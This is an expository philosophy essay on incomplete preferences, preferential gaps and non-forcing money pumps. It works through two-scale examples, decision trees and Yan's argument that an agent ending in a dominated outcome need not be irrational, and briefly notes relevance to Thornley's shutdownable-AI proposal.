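# Incomplete preferences and sequences of permissible choices that end in a dominated outcome

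## What is a preferential gap, and which choices does it permit?

An agent has incomplete preferences when, for at least one pair of options, it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. An agent here is anything that ranks options and chooses among them, such as a person, a company or a machine. Expected utility theory, the usual account of rational choice, rules out such pairs because it gives every option a number, and the agent must prefer the option with the higher number or be indifferent if the numbers are equal. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013) point out in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that the orthodox theory therefore has no advice for agents with incomplete preferences, although such agents are common in ordinary life.

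The main worry about such agents is that they can make a few choices, none of them against their own preferences, and end up with something they like less than what they could have had. Philosophers and economists have argued for decades about whether this shows that incomplete preferences are irrational. The question has recently become relevant to AI design too. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) answers critics of Elliott Thornley's proposal for AI systems that willingly shut down when someone presses a button. The proposal relies on gaps in the systems' preferences.

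### The basic relations

The whole vocabulary comes from one relation, weak preference. "X ≿ Y" means that the agent holds X to be at least as good as Y. From this follow:

- **Strict preference**, X ≻ Y: X ≿ Y, and not Y ≿ X.
- **Indifference**, X ∼ Y: X ≿ Y, and also Y ≿ X.
- **Preferential gap**, X ∥ Y: neither X ≿ Y nor Y ≿ X.

Expected utility theory requires weak preference (≿) to be complete and transitive. *Completeness* requires that for any options X and Y, X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X (or both). *Transitivity* requires that if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z. A preferential gap between X and Y is a failure of Completeness, in which neither X ≿ Y nor Y ≿ X.

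*Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson's book-length defence of expected utility theory, treats a preference as a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them. An agent can have this disposition without ever having compared the options, just as a calculator can produce a sum it hasn't stored. On this reading, Completeness doesn't require anyone to have considered every pair of options. It fails, leaving a preferential gap, only where the agent would compare two options and still not rank them.

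### The small-improvement test

Indifference and a preferential gap look alike from outside, since in both cases the agent prefers neither option. They differ in how the agent responds when one of the options gets slightly better. *The possibility of parity* (Chang 2002) gives the best-known illustration. To one drinker, a cup of Sumatra Gold coffee tastes neither better nor worse than a cup of Pearl Jasmine tea. She is then offered a slightly more fragrant Jasmine. She prefers it to the first tea, but she still does not prefer it to the coffee.

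If she had been indifferent between the coffee and the first tea, she would have preferred the better tea to the coffee. To see why, write C for the coffee, T for the first tea and T+ for the better tea, and suppose that T ∼ C. Since T+ ≿ T and T ≿ C, Transitivity gives T+ ≿ C. If C ≿ T+ also held, then T ≿ C and C ≿ T+ would together give T ≿ T+, which contradicts her preference for the better tea over the first. So T+ ≻ C. But she does not prefer the better tea to the coffee, so she was not indifferent between the coffee and the first tea.

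A slightly better version of an option, such as T+, is a *sweetening*, and a slightly worse version is a *souring*. The test also works with a souring. If an agent does not prefer the coffee to a slightly worse tea, the agent is not indifferent between the coffee and the original tea.

The argument is older than Chang's name for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, by Andersson and Hsieh, Leonard Savage hinted at a version for preferences in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce presented one in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. Joseph Raz later used the example of a choice between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, where a small improvement to the legal career does not make it better than the musical one.

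How much the test proves depends on what the drinker means. *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice*, a paper built around the same coffee and tea, describes her as reluctant to agree that the tea is better, worse or equal, which is weaker than judging all three claims false. Critics of the argument object that one of the three claims may be true of the drinks' value, even if it is indeterminate which. The test is therefore open to dispute as an argument about value. It seems to me stronger as a test of preference, because it depends only on whether the drinker in fact prefers the better tea to the coffee, and someone who cannot decide between them does not.

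### A gap from two scales

Preferential gaps arise naturally when an agent cares about two things and has no settled rate for trading one against the other. *Why Not Subagents?*, an essay by John Wentworth and David Lorell, uses pizza to show why a single number per option cannot represent these gaps. Someone prefers pepperoni to mushroom and has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If "no preference" meant "same number", pepperoni and mushroom would both have the same number as anchovy, and therefore as each other, but the person prefers pepperoni to mushroom, so their numbers must differ.

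Two numbers per option do the job. (Wlodek Rabinowicz notes that lists of numbers may still represent items that no single scale can rank.) Let the agent score each option on two scales, say the income and the enjoyment that a career brings, and let X ≿ Y hold exactly when X scores at least as high as Y on both. Take six options:

- A = (10, 4), with a sweetening A+ = (11, 5) and two sourings, A− = (9, 3) and A−− = (8, 2)
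- B = (4, 10), with a souring B− = (3, 9)

The A-versions are ranked A+ ≻ A ≻ A− ≻ A−−, and the B-versions are ranked B ≻ B−. No A-version is ranked above or below any B-version. The table shows each A-version's scores minus each B-version's scores.

| | B = (4, 10) | B− = (3, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| A+ = (11, 5) | +7, −5 | +8, −4 |
| A = (10, 4) | +6, −6 | +7, −5 |
| A− = (9, 3) | +5, −7 | +6, −6 |
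| A−− = (8, 2) | +4, −8 | +5, −7 |

Every cell has one plus and one minus because the A-version always scores higher on income and lower on enjoyment, so all eight pairs are gaps. The gaps are also wide. Adding five points to both of A's scores gives (15, 9), which still has a gap with B. The agent prefers the improved A only when the increase reaches six points, giving (16, 10).

These preferences satisfy Transitivity, because "at least as high on both scales" is a transitive relation. Having a gap is not, since the agent has a gap between A and B and another between B and A−, yet strictly prefers A to A−. This pattern violates only Completeness, but it would violate Transitivity if the agent were indifferent within each pair instead of having a gap. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives the example of a coffee drinker who is indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, and between two and three,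 because she cannot taste the difference, but who can taste the difference between one and three and prefers three.

We can also describe the same agent using weights, which helps with the rival theories below. Let income have a weight w between 0 and 1, and enjoyment the remaining weight, 1 − w. A is then worth 4 + 6w and B is worth 10 − 6w, so A is worth more when w is above 1/2 and B is worth more when w is below it. Sweetening A to A+ lowers this threshold to 5/12, and souring it to A− raises it to 7/12. Suppose the agent prefers X to Y only when X is worth at least as much as Y at every weight the agent admits, and more at one or more of them. If it admits every weight from 0 to 1, it has all the gaps in the table. If it admits only weights between 0.45 and 0.55, it still has a gap between A and B, but it prefers A+ to B. Gaps can therefore be narrow or wide, and the six options here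 were constructed to have wide ones.

### Which choices a gap permits

The usual choice rule for agents with gaps is *Maximality*, which permits an option if and only if the agent strictly prefers no other available option to it. If the options are A and B, the agent may pick either. If A− is also available, the agent may still pick A or B, but not A−, because it strictly prefers A to A−. If only A− and B are available, it may pick either.

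Seamus Bradley's *Pick the sugar* gives an example about holidays. A traveller cannot rank a safari against a scuba trip, and adding $50 of spending money to one trip does not make the traveller prefer it to the other. When each trip is offered both with and without the $50, the traveller may choose either trip, but only with the money. When the only options are the safari with $50 and the scuba trip without it, the traveller may choose the scuba trip. Whether an option is permissible therefore depends on which other options are available.

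Maximality forbids an option only when the agent prefers some available alternative. A stricter rule would require the chosen option to be at least as good as every alternative. If the agent's preferences are complete, the two rules agree, because any option to which the agent prefers nothing is at least as good as everything else. If the agent has a preferential gap between A and B, the stricter rule permits neither. An agent that had to take one of them would then choose wrongly whichever it took, even though it preferred neither to the other. This is the best reason for adopting Maximality instead.

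Not everyone thinks that is enough to justify a choice. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 1997 collection on the subject, Chang imagines a judge who must give first prize to one of two pianists. If their musical talent cannot be compared, she argues, the judge has no justification for choosing either. Raz answers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the reasons in favour of each option suffice to justify picking it. The worry about sequences of choices depends only on a weaker claim than either of theirs, that picking A or picking B does not go against the agent's preferences. This is true of Chang's judge, who has no preference between the pianists.

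Maximality also does not determine which permissible option the agent will take. The agent might toss a coin, follow a habit or always take the option on the left. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* therefore distinguishes what an agent may choose, what it must choose and what it actually chooses. Picking A over B does not show that the agent prefers A.

### What a gap might be

Philosophers disagree about what lies behind a gap, and their accounts mostly concern the value of the options rather than anyone's preferences.

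On the *incomparability* account, there is no positive fact about how the two options compare. Chang favours *parity*, a fourth relation beside better, worse and equal. In her example, Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable in creativity, although neither is more creative and they are not equally creative. John Broome, in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, holds that the phenomenon is *vagueness*. His example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose in wartime France between staying with his mother and leaving to join the Free French Forces. "Better" is vague, as "bald" is, and staying is better on some ways of sharpening the word, while leaving is better on others. The weights in the two-scale example can serve as Broome's sharpenings, with A ahead on some and B on others. On the *ignorance* account, one option is better or they are exactly equal, but the chooser cannot tell which.

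The choice problem arises on every one of these accounts. An agent can compare A and B, find that the comparison does not settle the choice, and find the same when A− replaces A. *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* deliberately relies on none of the accounts in its argument about sequences. On the ignorance account, however, a gap remains only if the agent cannot, or does not, assign exact probabilities to how much better or worse A is than B. An agent that did so could average over those probabilities, and its preferences would then be complete.

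### Decision trees and plans

To study several choices in a row, theorists draw a decision tree. Each square is a *choice node*, where the agent must choose. The lines leaving it are the agent's options, and each leads to another node or a final outcome. Trees for uncertain situations add chance nodes, where chance determines which line the agent follows. In the trees of *Money-Pump Arguments*, the agent knows the whole tree before it starts and its preferences stay the same throughout, so any loss it suffers isn't due to surprise or changing preferences.

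Take a small tree. At node 1 the agent can take B, which ends the matter, or go on to node 2, where it chooses between A and A−. A *plan* says what the agent will choose at every node it may reach. This tree has four:

| Choice at node 1 | Choice at node 2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| take B | A | B |
| take B | A− | B |
| go on | A | A |
| go on | A− | A− |

The first two plans lead to the same outcome and differ only in what the agent would do at a node it never reaches. That difference matters when the agent works backwards from the end of the tree, because what it would do at node 2 determines the value of continuing at node 1.

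An agent that follows Maximality at each node avoids a dominated outcome here. If it reaches node 2, it must pick A, because A and A− are both available there. If A and B are swapped, the agent can take A at node 1 or go on to a choice between A− and B. At node 2 it may then pick either option, including A−, which is worse than the A it turned down at node 1.

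## How can permissible choices add up to a loss when nobody exploits the agent?

Suppose an agent with the two-scale preferences for income and enjoyment holds A = (10, 4). It swaps A for B = (4, 10), and then swaps B for A− = (9, 3). The agent has a preferential gap between the two options in each swap, so neither swap goes against its preferences. But it now holds A−, and it strictly prefers A, which it started with.

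The loss arises because the agent makes two choices instead of one. Maximality would forbid A− if A were still available, but A is gone by the time the agent can take A−. *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* compares two cases. In the first, the agent faces A, B, A− and B− all at once and would clearly do worse by taking A− or B−. In the second, the same four options are spread over two steps, and the agent can reach A− or B− without ever choosing something it ranks below an available alternative.

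### Three trees

Three small trees show the forms this loss can take. In each, the agent knows the whole tree in advance. For now, suppose it judges each swap separately, comparing what it holds with what it could have instead.

- *Single-souring tree:* the agent keeps A, or it takes B and then chooses between B and A−.
- *Single-sweetening tree:* the agent keeps A, or it takes B and then chooses between B and A+ = (11, 5).
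- *Four-outcome tree:* the agent chooses A or B. It then keeps what it chose or swaps it for a soured version of the other, so A can become B− = (3, 9) and B can become A−.

Every choice here is between an A-version and a B-version, so Maximality permits both options. How often the agent ends up with a dominated outcome therefore depends on how it picks between them. The simplest assumption is that it tosses a fair coin each time.

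| Tree | Chance of each outcome | Dominated outcomes | Chance of ending dominated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-souring | A 1/2, B 1/4, A− 1/4 | A− | 1/4 |
| Single-sweetening | A 1/2, B 1/4, A+ 1/4 | A | 1/2 |
| Four-outcome | A 1/4, B− 1/4, B 1/4, A− 1/4 | A− and B− | 1/2 |

In the single-souring tree, the agent ends up with a dominated outcome only if both coin tosses come up for swapping, which happens a quarter of the time. In the single-sweetening tree, keeping A is enough, because the agent could have gone on to A+. B is not dominated there, since the agent has a preferential gap between B and A+. In the four-outcome tree, only the second toss determines whether the agent ends up with a soured good, whichever good it chooses first.

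If the agent accepts each swap with probability p, its chance of a dominated outcome is p² in the single-souring tree, 1 − p in the single-sweetening tree and p in the four-outcome tree. No value of p rules out a dominated outcome in all three. An agent that never swaps is certain to miss A+ in the single-sweetening tree, and one that always swaps is certain to end up with a soured good in the other two.

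Looking ahead can help the agent avoid the loss in some of these trees, as Gustafsson's discussion in *Money-Pump Arguments* shows. An agent at the start of the single-souring tree can see that if it gives up A, it might later pick either B or A−. It prefers A to A− and does not prefer B to A, so giving up A could lead to an outcome it likes less but not to one it likes more. A cautious agent therefore keeps A. Similar reasoning favours giving up A in the single-sweetening tree, where the agent prefers A+ to A and does not prefer A to B.

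In the four-outcome tree, whether the agent starts with A or with B, it reaches a point where it may permissibly take a soured version of the good it turned down. Both first choices carry the same risk, so an agent that foresees the danger still has no safer way to begin. This makes the four-outcome tree the hardest of the three to dismiss as a failure of foresight.

### Accepting a loss and missing a gain

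An agent that finishes the single-souring tree with A− ends up worse off than it started, because it gave up A and got back a worse version. An agent that finishes the single-sweetening tree with A has missed the chance of something better, but it hasn't lost anything it held.

The four-outcome tree falls somewhere between these. An agent might choose A and then swap it for B−. It has a gap between A and B−, so by its own preferences the swap leaves it no worse off. It never held B, but it could have had B by choosing it instead of A and keeping it.

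All of these outcomes are dominated, since in each case another plan would have given the agent something it strictly prefers. Gustafsson thinks the difference between them matters. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, he treats knowingly paying for what one could have kept for free as the sign of irrationality. He argues that ending up with less than another plan would have given is not enough to show irrationality, because agents with perfectly good preferences sometimes cannot avoid it.

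His example is an endless series of offers made to someone who prefers more money to less. Each offer adds to the person's money, and the person can stop at any point and keep it all. Anyone who accepts every offer has to give the money back and pay a penalty. Stopping after any number of offers is worse than stopping one offer later, and never stopping is worse than refusing the first offer. So for every plan, there is another whose outcome the person prefers, and the preference for more money can hardly be at fault.

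The example shows that missing a gain is not always a fault, but I don't think it excuses the agent in the three trees above. Those trees are finite, and each contains at least one plan whose outcome no other plan beats. The agent that kept A in the single-sweetening tree could have had A+ by swapping twice. It is also unclear why an agent that cares only about the final outcome should mind one kind of loss more than the other. Ending with A instead of A+ leaves it one point lower on each scale, and so does ending with A− instead of A.

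The distinction does affect who could profit. If the agent starts with A and ends with A minus a payment, somebody may have collected that payment, whereas nobody has taken anything from an agent that starts and ends with A.

### A chain of swaps

Even a loss of one point on each scale can matter, because the agent can repeat the pattern and the losses then add up.

Suppose each accepted swap replaces the agent's good with one of the other kind and also deducts one point on both scales. Starting from A, the agent moves as follows.

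| Swaps accepted | Kind of good | Scores | Change from the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | (10, 4) | |
| 1 | B | (3, 9) | −7, +5 |
| 2 | A | (8, 2) | +5, −7 |
| 3 | B | (1, 7) | −7, +5 |
| 4 | A | (6, 0) | +5, −7 |

The unsoured goods A and B differ by six points on each scale, in opposite directions. Each swap also takes one point off each scale, so the agent gains five points on one and loses seven on the other. Earlier swaps don't change these amounts, because they lower both goods equally. The agent therefore has a preferential gap between the two goods in every swap. Maximality permits each swap however many points the agent has already lost, so the scores can keep falling, even below zero.

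A single swap does no harm by the agent's own preferences. It leaves the agent with B− = (3, 9), and no plan would have led to anything the agent prefers, because the chain never offers the unsoured B. A second swap leaves the agent with A−− = (8, 2), which is dominated because it is two points worse than A on both scales. Every longer run also ends in a dominated outcome, because the agent prefers A to all later versions of A and B− to all later versions of B.

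Now suppose that the agent gets 20 offers and tosses a fair coin to decide on each one. If it declines a swap, it gets the same offer next time. On average it accepts 10 swaps, so its expected loss is 10 points on each scale, compared with the unsoured version of whichever kind of good it ends up with. It avoids a dominated outcome only if it accepts no swaps or exactly one. This happens in 21 of the 2²⁰ possible sequences of tosses, a chance of about 1 in 50,000.

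Narrower gaps slow the chain down but don't stop it. The agent that admits only weights between 0.45 and 0.55 for income would refuse every swap with a one-point penalty on each scale, because the seven-point loss outweighs the five-point gain at all of those weights. If the penalty is half a point instead, the agent again has a gap between what it holds and what it could get, but it needs twice as many swaps to lose the same amount.

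The chain needs a gap that survives sourings on both sides, whereas the single-souring tree needs only a gap that survives a souring of A. *Money-Pump Arguments* defends this symmetry as a requirement of rationality, on the grounds that if an agent is so perplexed about how two options compare that slightly worsening one makes no difference, slightly worsening the other should make no difference either. In the two-scale example, the symmetry holds automatically.

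### Losses without an exploiter

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, traces the single-souring tree to page 11 of Ruth Chang's 1997 introduction. Chang imagines that she is about to drink a cup of hot, fresh tea when someone offers her a coffee in exchange. She cannot compare the two for taste, and she accepts. Before she can sip the coffee, the same person offers to swap it for a cup of tea that is not quite so hot or fresh as the first. She cannot compare this tea with the coffee either, and she accepts again. She ends up with tea that she finds definitely less tasty than the tea she gave up.

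Chang uses the story against philosophers who hold that a choice between incomparable options can be justified. If both trades are justified, she argues, so is a series of choices that leads from something better to something worse, and enough repetitions would leave people with "lives barely worth living". She calls someone who chooses this way a "merit pump" and asks her opponents for a principled account of why becoming one is practically irrational.

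Someone offers the trades in Chang's story, but the drinker's loss doesn't depend on that person's motives. The drinker would be just as badly off if the other person poured the hot tea down the sink. EJT similarly distinguishes choosing a dominated strategy, which an agent can do whether or not anyone benefits, from being exploited, which requires that the agent's loss be someone else's gain.

John Broome's case of Abraham involves no trader. It comes from *Are Intentions Reasons?* (2001) and appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice*. God tells Abraham to take his son Isaac to a mountain and sacrifice him there. Obeying would show submission to God, and disobeying would save Isaac's life. Broome assumes that these values are so different that neither option is better and the two are not equally good. It is therefore permissible for Abraham to set out.

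At the foot of the mountain, Abraham can still turn back, and that seems permissible too. Saving Isaac is now slightly worse than it would have been at home, because the journey has already badly damaged the trust between father and son. But this small worsening does not make it worse than the sacrifice. If Abraham turns back, he ends up with a definitely worse outcome than if he had refused to leave.

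This is the single-souring tree, with staying at home as A, turning back as A− and the sacrifice as B. The damaged trust takes the place of the payment, but nobody receives anything. The case also depends on Abraham learning nothing along the way, and in Broome's telling he already knows at home everything he knows at the mountain. If he had set out to discover what God really wanted, the information might have been worth the damage.

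Broome's case concerns the value of the options, not Abraham's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the problem can arise even when the values are not truly incommensurable. People often treat very different options as unranked because comparing them exactly would be too hard. Someone who does this can make the same two choices as Abraham, even if a complete ranking exists.

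Institutions can face the four-outcome tree in the same way. *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* opens with a choice between criminal justice reform and healthcare reform as a policy goal. Suppose a government cannot rank them and begins with healthcare. Halfway through its term it switches to criminal justice, and in the time left it can pass only a weaker version of the reform it could have passed by starting there. If it had instead switched from criminal justice to healthcare, it would have passed a weaker healthcare reform. The paper describes agents who switch in such trees as money pumping themselves.

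### Forcing and non-forcing pumps

Philosophers usually discuss these losses as money pumps, but the classic money pump involves *cyclic* preferences rather than incomplete ones. In the opening example of *Money-Pump Arguments*, set in 1955, a dean has three contracts for a job candidate: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because in each case the extra prestige is worth a little less pay. But the candidate also prefers assistant to full, because the difference in pay is large enough to outweigh the prestige, so the preferences form a cycle.

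The candidate starts with the full professorship and pays the dean $20 to exchange it for the assistant post. The candidate then pays $20 to move to the associate post and another $20 to get the full professorship back. The candidate now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can offer the same trades again.

In each of these trades, the candidate strictly prefers the new contract, even after paying for it. Gustafsson assumes that anyone who prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin, so they would still prefer it after a small enough payment. When an agent has a preferential gap between two options, it lacks a preference between them, and a small enough payment doesn't change that. Paying to swap is therefore permissible, although the agent doesn't prefer it to keeping what it has.

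A candidate who foresees the whole series of offers can avoid the loss in this version by stopping at the assistant post. Gustafsson therefore describes another arrangement, in which the first offer is to pay a little and keep the full professorship, with no further offers. If the candidate refuses, the associate post comes next, and if the candidate refuses that, the assistant post comes last. Working backwards, the candidate would accept the assistant post at the end, since they prefer it to the full professorship. They would accept the associate post before that, since they prefer it to the assistant post. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to the associate post, and the candidate prefers to pay and remain a full professor. They end up paying to keep a post they could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

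This is a *forcing* money pump, since the agent is rationally required to go along at every step. In a *non-forcing* pump, no step is rationally forbidden, but the agent may also rationally refuse at one or more of them. The single-souring tree is non-forcing when the agent judges each swap on its own, because the agent could then decline either one without acting against its preferences. Gustafsson's definition requires only that no step be forbidden. Someone who agrees with Chang that choices between incomparable options have no justification can still accept that the pump is non-forcing, provided they don't think such choices are forbidden.

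Cyclic preferences can also lead to a loss without an exploiter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, who wears an electrical device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may move up one setting, permanently, and receive $10,000. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each week he strictly prefers to move up. At the top he would have $10 million and be in excruciating pain, and he would prefer to be back at 0 without the money. His preferences form a cycle and favour every step, whereas the agent's preferences in the chain of swaps contain no cycle and favour none of the steps.

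An exploiter therefore can't rely on profiting from agents with gaps. EJT illustrates gaps with a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Suppose the agent owns the egg and a dealer owns the album. In the single-souring tree, the dealer first offers the album for the egg, then offers the egg back for the album and a dollar. If the agent decides each trade by tossing a coin, the dealer makes a dollar a quarter of the time. Half the time the agent refuses the first trade and nothing changes hands. In the remaining quarter of cases, the agent keeps the album and the dealer is left with an egg he may not have wanted. The four-outcome tree is no better for the dealer, since he may again have to give up one good for the other. Gustafsson concludes in *Money-Pump Arguments* that such pumps are implausible as exploitation schemes, and then constructs a four-node tree meant to force agents with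 gaps to pay.

The agent has no such reason to be reassured by the odds. One time in four it ends up with the egg and a dollar less, and the other outcomes don't make up for this loss, because it does not prefer the album to the egg it already had.

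## If each choice was permissible, has the agent made a mistake?

An agent that swaps A for B and then B for A− ends up worse off by its own preferences, although each swap was permissible. In *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* (*Politics, Philosophy & Economics*, 2022), Leo Yan argues that such an agent need not be less rational than one that avoids the loss. Yan denies that the swaps were a mistake, either individually or in combination.

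### Three principles that conflict

Yan starts with three principles that seem plausible on their own:

- *Comparative Money Pump Principle:* where no risk is involved, it is less rational to make a series of choices that one knows will turn out worse than another available series than to make a series of which one does not know this.
- *Sequence-Constituent Principle:* if one series of choices is more rational than another, some of the individual choices must also differ in rationality, in a way that favours the more rational series.
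- *Rationality-Availability Principle:* if only the value of the options matters, and it is more rational to take one than another, then something about how the currently available options compare must favour the more rational one.

The Rationality-Availability Principle is close to Decision-Tree Separability, a principle from the literature on money pumps. Under Decision-Tree Separability, what is rational at a point in a decision tree depends only on what the agent can still reach from there.

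All three principles are comparative, and none implies that any choice is fully rational. The argument therefore works even if Chang is right that nothing justifies a choice between incomparable options.

To show that the principles conflict, Yan uses two versions of the four-outcome tree that mirror each other. The only new option is B+ = (5, 11), a sweetening of B.

| | First choice | Second choice, after an A-version | Second choice, after a B-version |
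|---|---|---|---|
| Tree 1 | A+ or B | keep A+ or take B− | keep B or take A |
| Tree 2 | A or B+ | keep A or take B | keep B+ or take A− |

The contradiction takes four steps.

1. Suppose the agent takes B in tree 1. If it then swaps B for A, it ends up with A when it could have had A+. If it keeps B, no other series would have given it anything it prefers. By the Comparative Money Pump Principle, swapping makes for a less rational series than keeping B.
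2. Both series begin with the same choice of B over A+. By the Sequence-Constituent Principle, the difference must lie in the second choice, so keeping B must be more rational than taking A.
3. Now suppose the agent takes A in tree 2. If it swaps A for B, it ends up with B when it could have had B+, whereas keeping A leaves it with an outcome that nothing beats. By the same reasoning, keeping A must be more rational than taking B.
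4. In both trees, the second choice is between A and B. By the Rationality-Availability Principle, the comparison between A and B must favour B in tree 1 and A in tree 2. But it is the same comparison, so it cannot do both.

Something favours each option, since A scores higher on income and B on enjoyment. But this is true in both trees, so it cannot explain why enjoyment should decide the choice in tree 1 and income in tree 2.

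The argument needs both trees. If there were only tree 1, someone who thinks that gaps reflect ignorance could say that B really is better than A, so the agent should keep it. But nobody can consistently say that B is better than A in tree 1 and that A is better than B in tree 2.

### Can a series be irrational when its choices are not?

We could drop the Sequence-Constituent Principle and assess a series separately from the choices in it. In the four-outcome tree, each choice would then be rational, but the series of choosing A and then swapping it for B− would be irrational.

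Yan asks what an agent that has already taken A should do when it can swap A for B−. The swap is permissible as a single choice, but it would complete an irrational series. If there is no overall verdict, the agent gets conflicting advice, and this would happen constantly, because every choice completes many series, including the series of all the agent's choices so far. If the overall verdict always matches the verdict on the single choice, the verdict on the series makes no difference to what the agent should do. If the overall verdict sometimes matches the verdict on the series instead, it depends on more than the options now available, which violates the Rationality-Availability Principle.

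The weights from the two-scale example show why someone might still want to judge the series separately. A is worth at least as much as B only if the weight on income is at least 1/2, and B− is worth at least as much as A only if that weight is at most 5/12. So some weights make choosing A over B right and others make swapping A for B− right, but no weight makes both right. Someone who agrees with Broome that gaps are a kind of vagueness could say that each choice is indeterminately rational while the series is definitely irrational. Yan considers this view in a note and replies that its defenders must still explain what the agent should do at the second choice.

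They could answer that the verdict on the series has no bearing on the second choice. Yan calls such a verdict "rationally toothless", which seems too harsh, because it could still guide an agent that has not yet started. Yan accepts that most of us would advise someone about to enter the four-outcome tree to pick A or B and stick with it. That advice is useful beforehand, even if ignoring it later is not a further mistake.

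### A game in which neither player errs

Yan keeps the other two principles and gives up the Comparative Money Pump Principle, using an analogy with game theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If both defect, each gets 2 points, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. On the standard analysis, neither player is irrational. (Yan notes that the philosopher David Gauthier disagrees.)

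Yan then describes a game called *Equilibria Everywhere*. Two players have the same preferences, including a gap between every A-version and every B-version. Player 1 chooses A or B, Player 2 chooses Stay or Switch, and both receive the outcome shown.

| | Player 2 chooses Stay | Player 2 chooses Switch |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses A | A | B− |
| Player 1 chooses B | B | A− |

A pair of choices is a *Nash equilibrium* if neither player can get an outcome they prefer by changing only their own choice. Here all four pairs are equilibria, because a change by one player always swaps an A-version for a B-version or vice versa, and neither player has a preference between them.

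Both outcomes in the Switch column are still *Pareto inferior*, meaning another outcome is better for both players. For instance, both players prefer B to B−, but they can get from B− to B only if both change their choices. Yan concludes that neither player is irrational for ending up with B−.

Yan then turns the two players into one person in three steps. First, the players choose for someone else, like two parents who want exactly the same things for their child. Second, Player 2 learns what Player 1 chose before choosing. Player 2 still has no preference after learning that Player 1 chose A, because there is a preferential gap between A and B−. Third, Yan replaces the players with one person who chooses at two times, which gives the four-outcome tree. Yan argues that if the two players did nothing irrational, neither did the one person.

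### Is one person at two times like two players?

The comparison with the prisoner's dilemma is weaker than it looks. We excuse the players there because each gains by defecting, but in Equilibria Everywhere nobody gains when Player 2 switches. Player 2 can also avoid a Pareto-inferior outcome by choosing Stay, whatever Player 1 does.

Whether Player 2 knows Player 1's choice also matters. Suppose Player 2 must choose without knowing it, and thinks Player 1 tossed a fair coin. Stay then gives an even chance of A or B, which averages 7 points on each scale. Switch gives an even chance of B− or A−, which averages 6 on each. If Player 2 compares average scores, Stay is better on both scales and Maximality forbids Switch. The same is true for any probability of A between 5/12 and 7/12. Once Player 2 learns how the coin landed, Stay is no longer better on both scales, so Switch becomes permissible.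 This knowledge therefore changes which strategies are rational for this player, although Yan argues that it makes no difference.

Yan could avoid this problem by starting with players who choose one after the other. Suppose a mother chooses A for her child. The father then swaps A for B−, though he could have left A in place without giving anything up. He knows what she chose and wants the same things for the child as she does, so he cannot blame the result on a failure to communicate or on conflicting interests.

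He can still say that he doesn't prefer A to B−, and he doesn't gain that preference just because coordinating was easy. This is a reasonable defence of his choice, but a worse defence of the parents as a couple, who gave their child something they both like less than what they could have given. We can criticise a couple or a government for a result like this without finding any one member who chose wrongly.

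The person in the four-outcome tree corresponds to the couple, since the same person made both choices. Yan's argument therefore supports the claim that the person made no mistake at either time. It supports the claim that the person made no mistake at all only if rationality applies to people at particular times and never over time.

Brian Hedden defends this view in *Time-slice rationality*, where he argues that when we judge rationality, one person at two times is not importantly different from two people. A *time-slice* is a person as they are at one time. Lenman quotes the two central claims of Hedden's book in a critical review, *Reasons without Humans*. The first is that every requirement of rationality concerns a single time. The second is that when you work out how you should be now, your beliefs about your attitudes at other times play the same role as your beliefs about other people's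 attitudes.

Yan shares this approach but applies it to actions, whereas Hedden applies it to attitudes. Hedden's main example is a Russian nobleman whose preferences shift over time, which forces him into a bad series of choices. A preferential gap doesn't force the agent into a loss, and another agent with the same preferences could avoid it. Yan uses the Rationality-Availability Principle and the comparison with two people to argue that the agent who suffers the loss is no less rational for having failed to avoid it.

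*If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* defines a requirement as irreducibly *diachronic* if someone can violate it without violating any requirement that applies at a single time. A requirement to avoid dominated sequences would be irreducibly diachronic if each choice is permissible. (Gustafsson denies that each is, and argues that the first step is irrational.) Anyone who accepts Hedden's view must therefore reject such a requirement, but someone who is sure that the agent made a mistake, and cannot find it in either choice, has a reason to reject his view.

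Hedden's view also applies to belief, and he accepts that it conflicts with Conditionalization, a standard rule for revising beliefs in response to new evidence.

Another reason for doubt comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which distinguishes two kinds of people who choose inconsistently over time. Some have changed so much that they have no lasting concerns, and for them inconsistency may be inevitable. Others remain accountable to lasting concerns that their own choices serve badly. The agent in the four-outcome tree is like the second group, because its preferences never change and its choices leave it worse off by those preferences. A defender of Hedden could reply that the two parents also share their preferences and are still two people, but that doesn't show that we should judge one person as if they were two.

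### Is it a fallacy to look back?

We could instead give up the Rationality-Availability Principle and say that taking B− is a mistake because the agent earlier turned down B, even though B is no longer available. Thornley's proposed rule for artificial agents also depends on past choices, since it forbids them from choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down.

Yan objects that looking back commits the sunk-cost fallacy, which is letting costs you can no longer avoid influence what you do next. As Steele (1996) explains, the usual argument against doing this is that the cost of an action is what you give up by taking it, so only costs you can still avoid should count when you decide what to do.

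Yan borrows Steele's example of a half-built canal. Hillary has paid for the first half, and people sometimes think this gives her a reason to finish it. Suppose she would not have thought the canal worth completing if the first half had been a natural feature of the landscape. Economists say she should make the same decision in both cases.

Yan gives a parallel example with drinks. Two people each hold a cup of Sumatra Gold coffee and can swap it for Pearl Jasmine tea. The first was given the coffee. The second chose it over a slightly better jasmine tea, which is no longer available. If the second person swaps, she ends up with a worse tea than the one she turned down. Yan asks why this should give her more reason to keep the coffee than the first person has.

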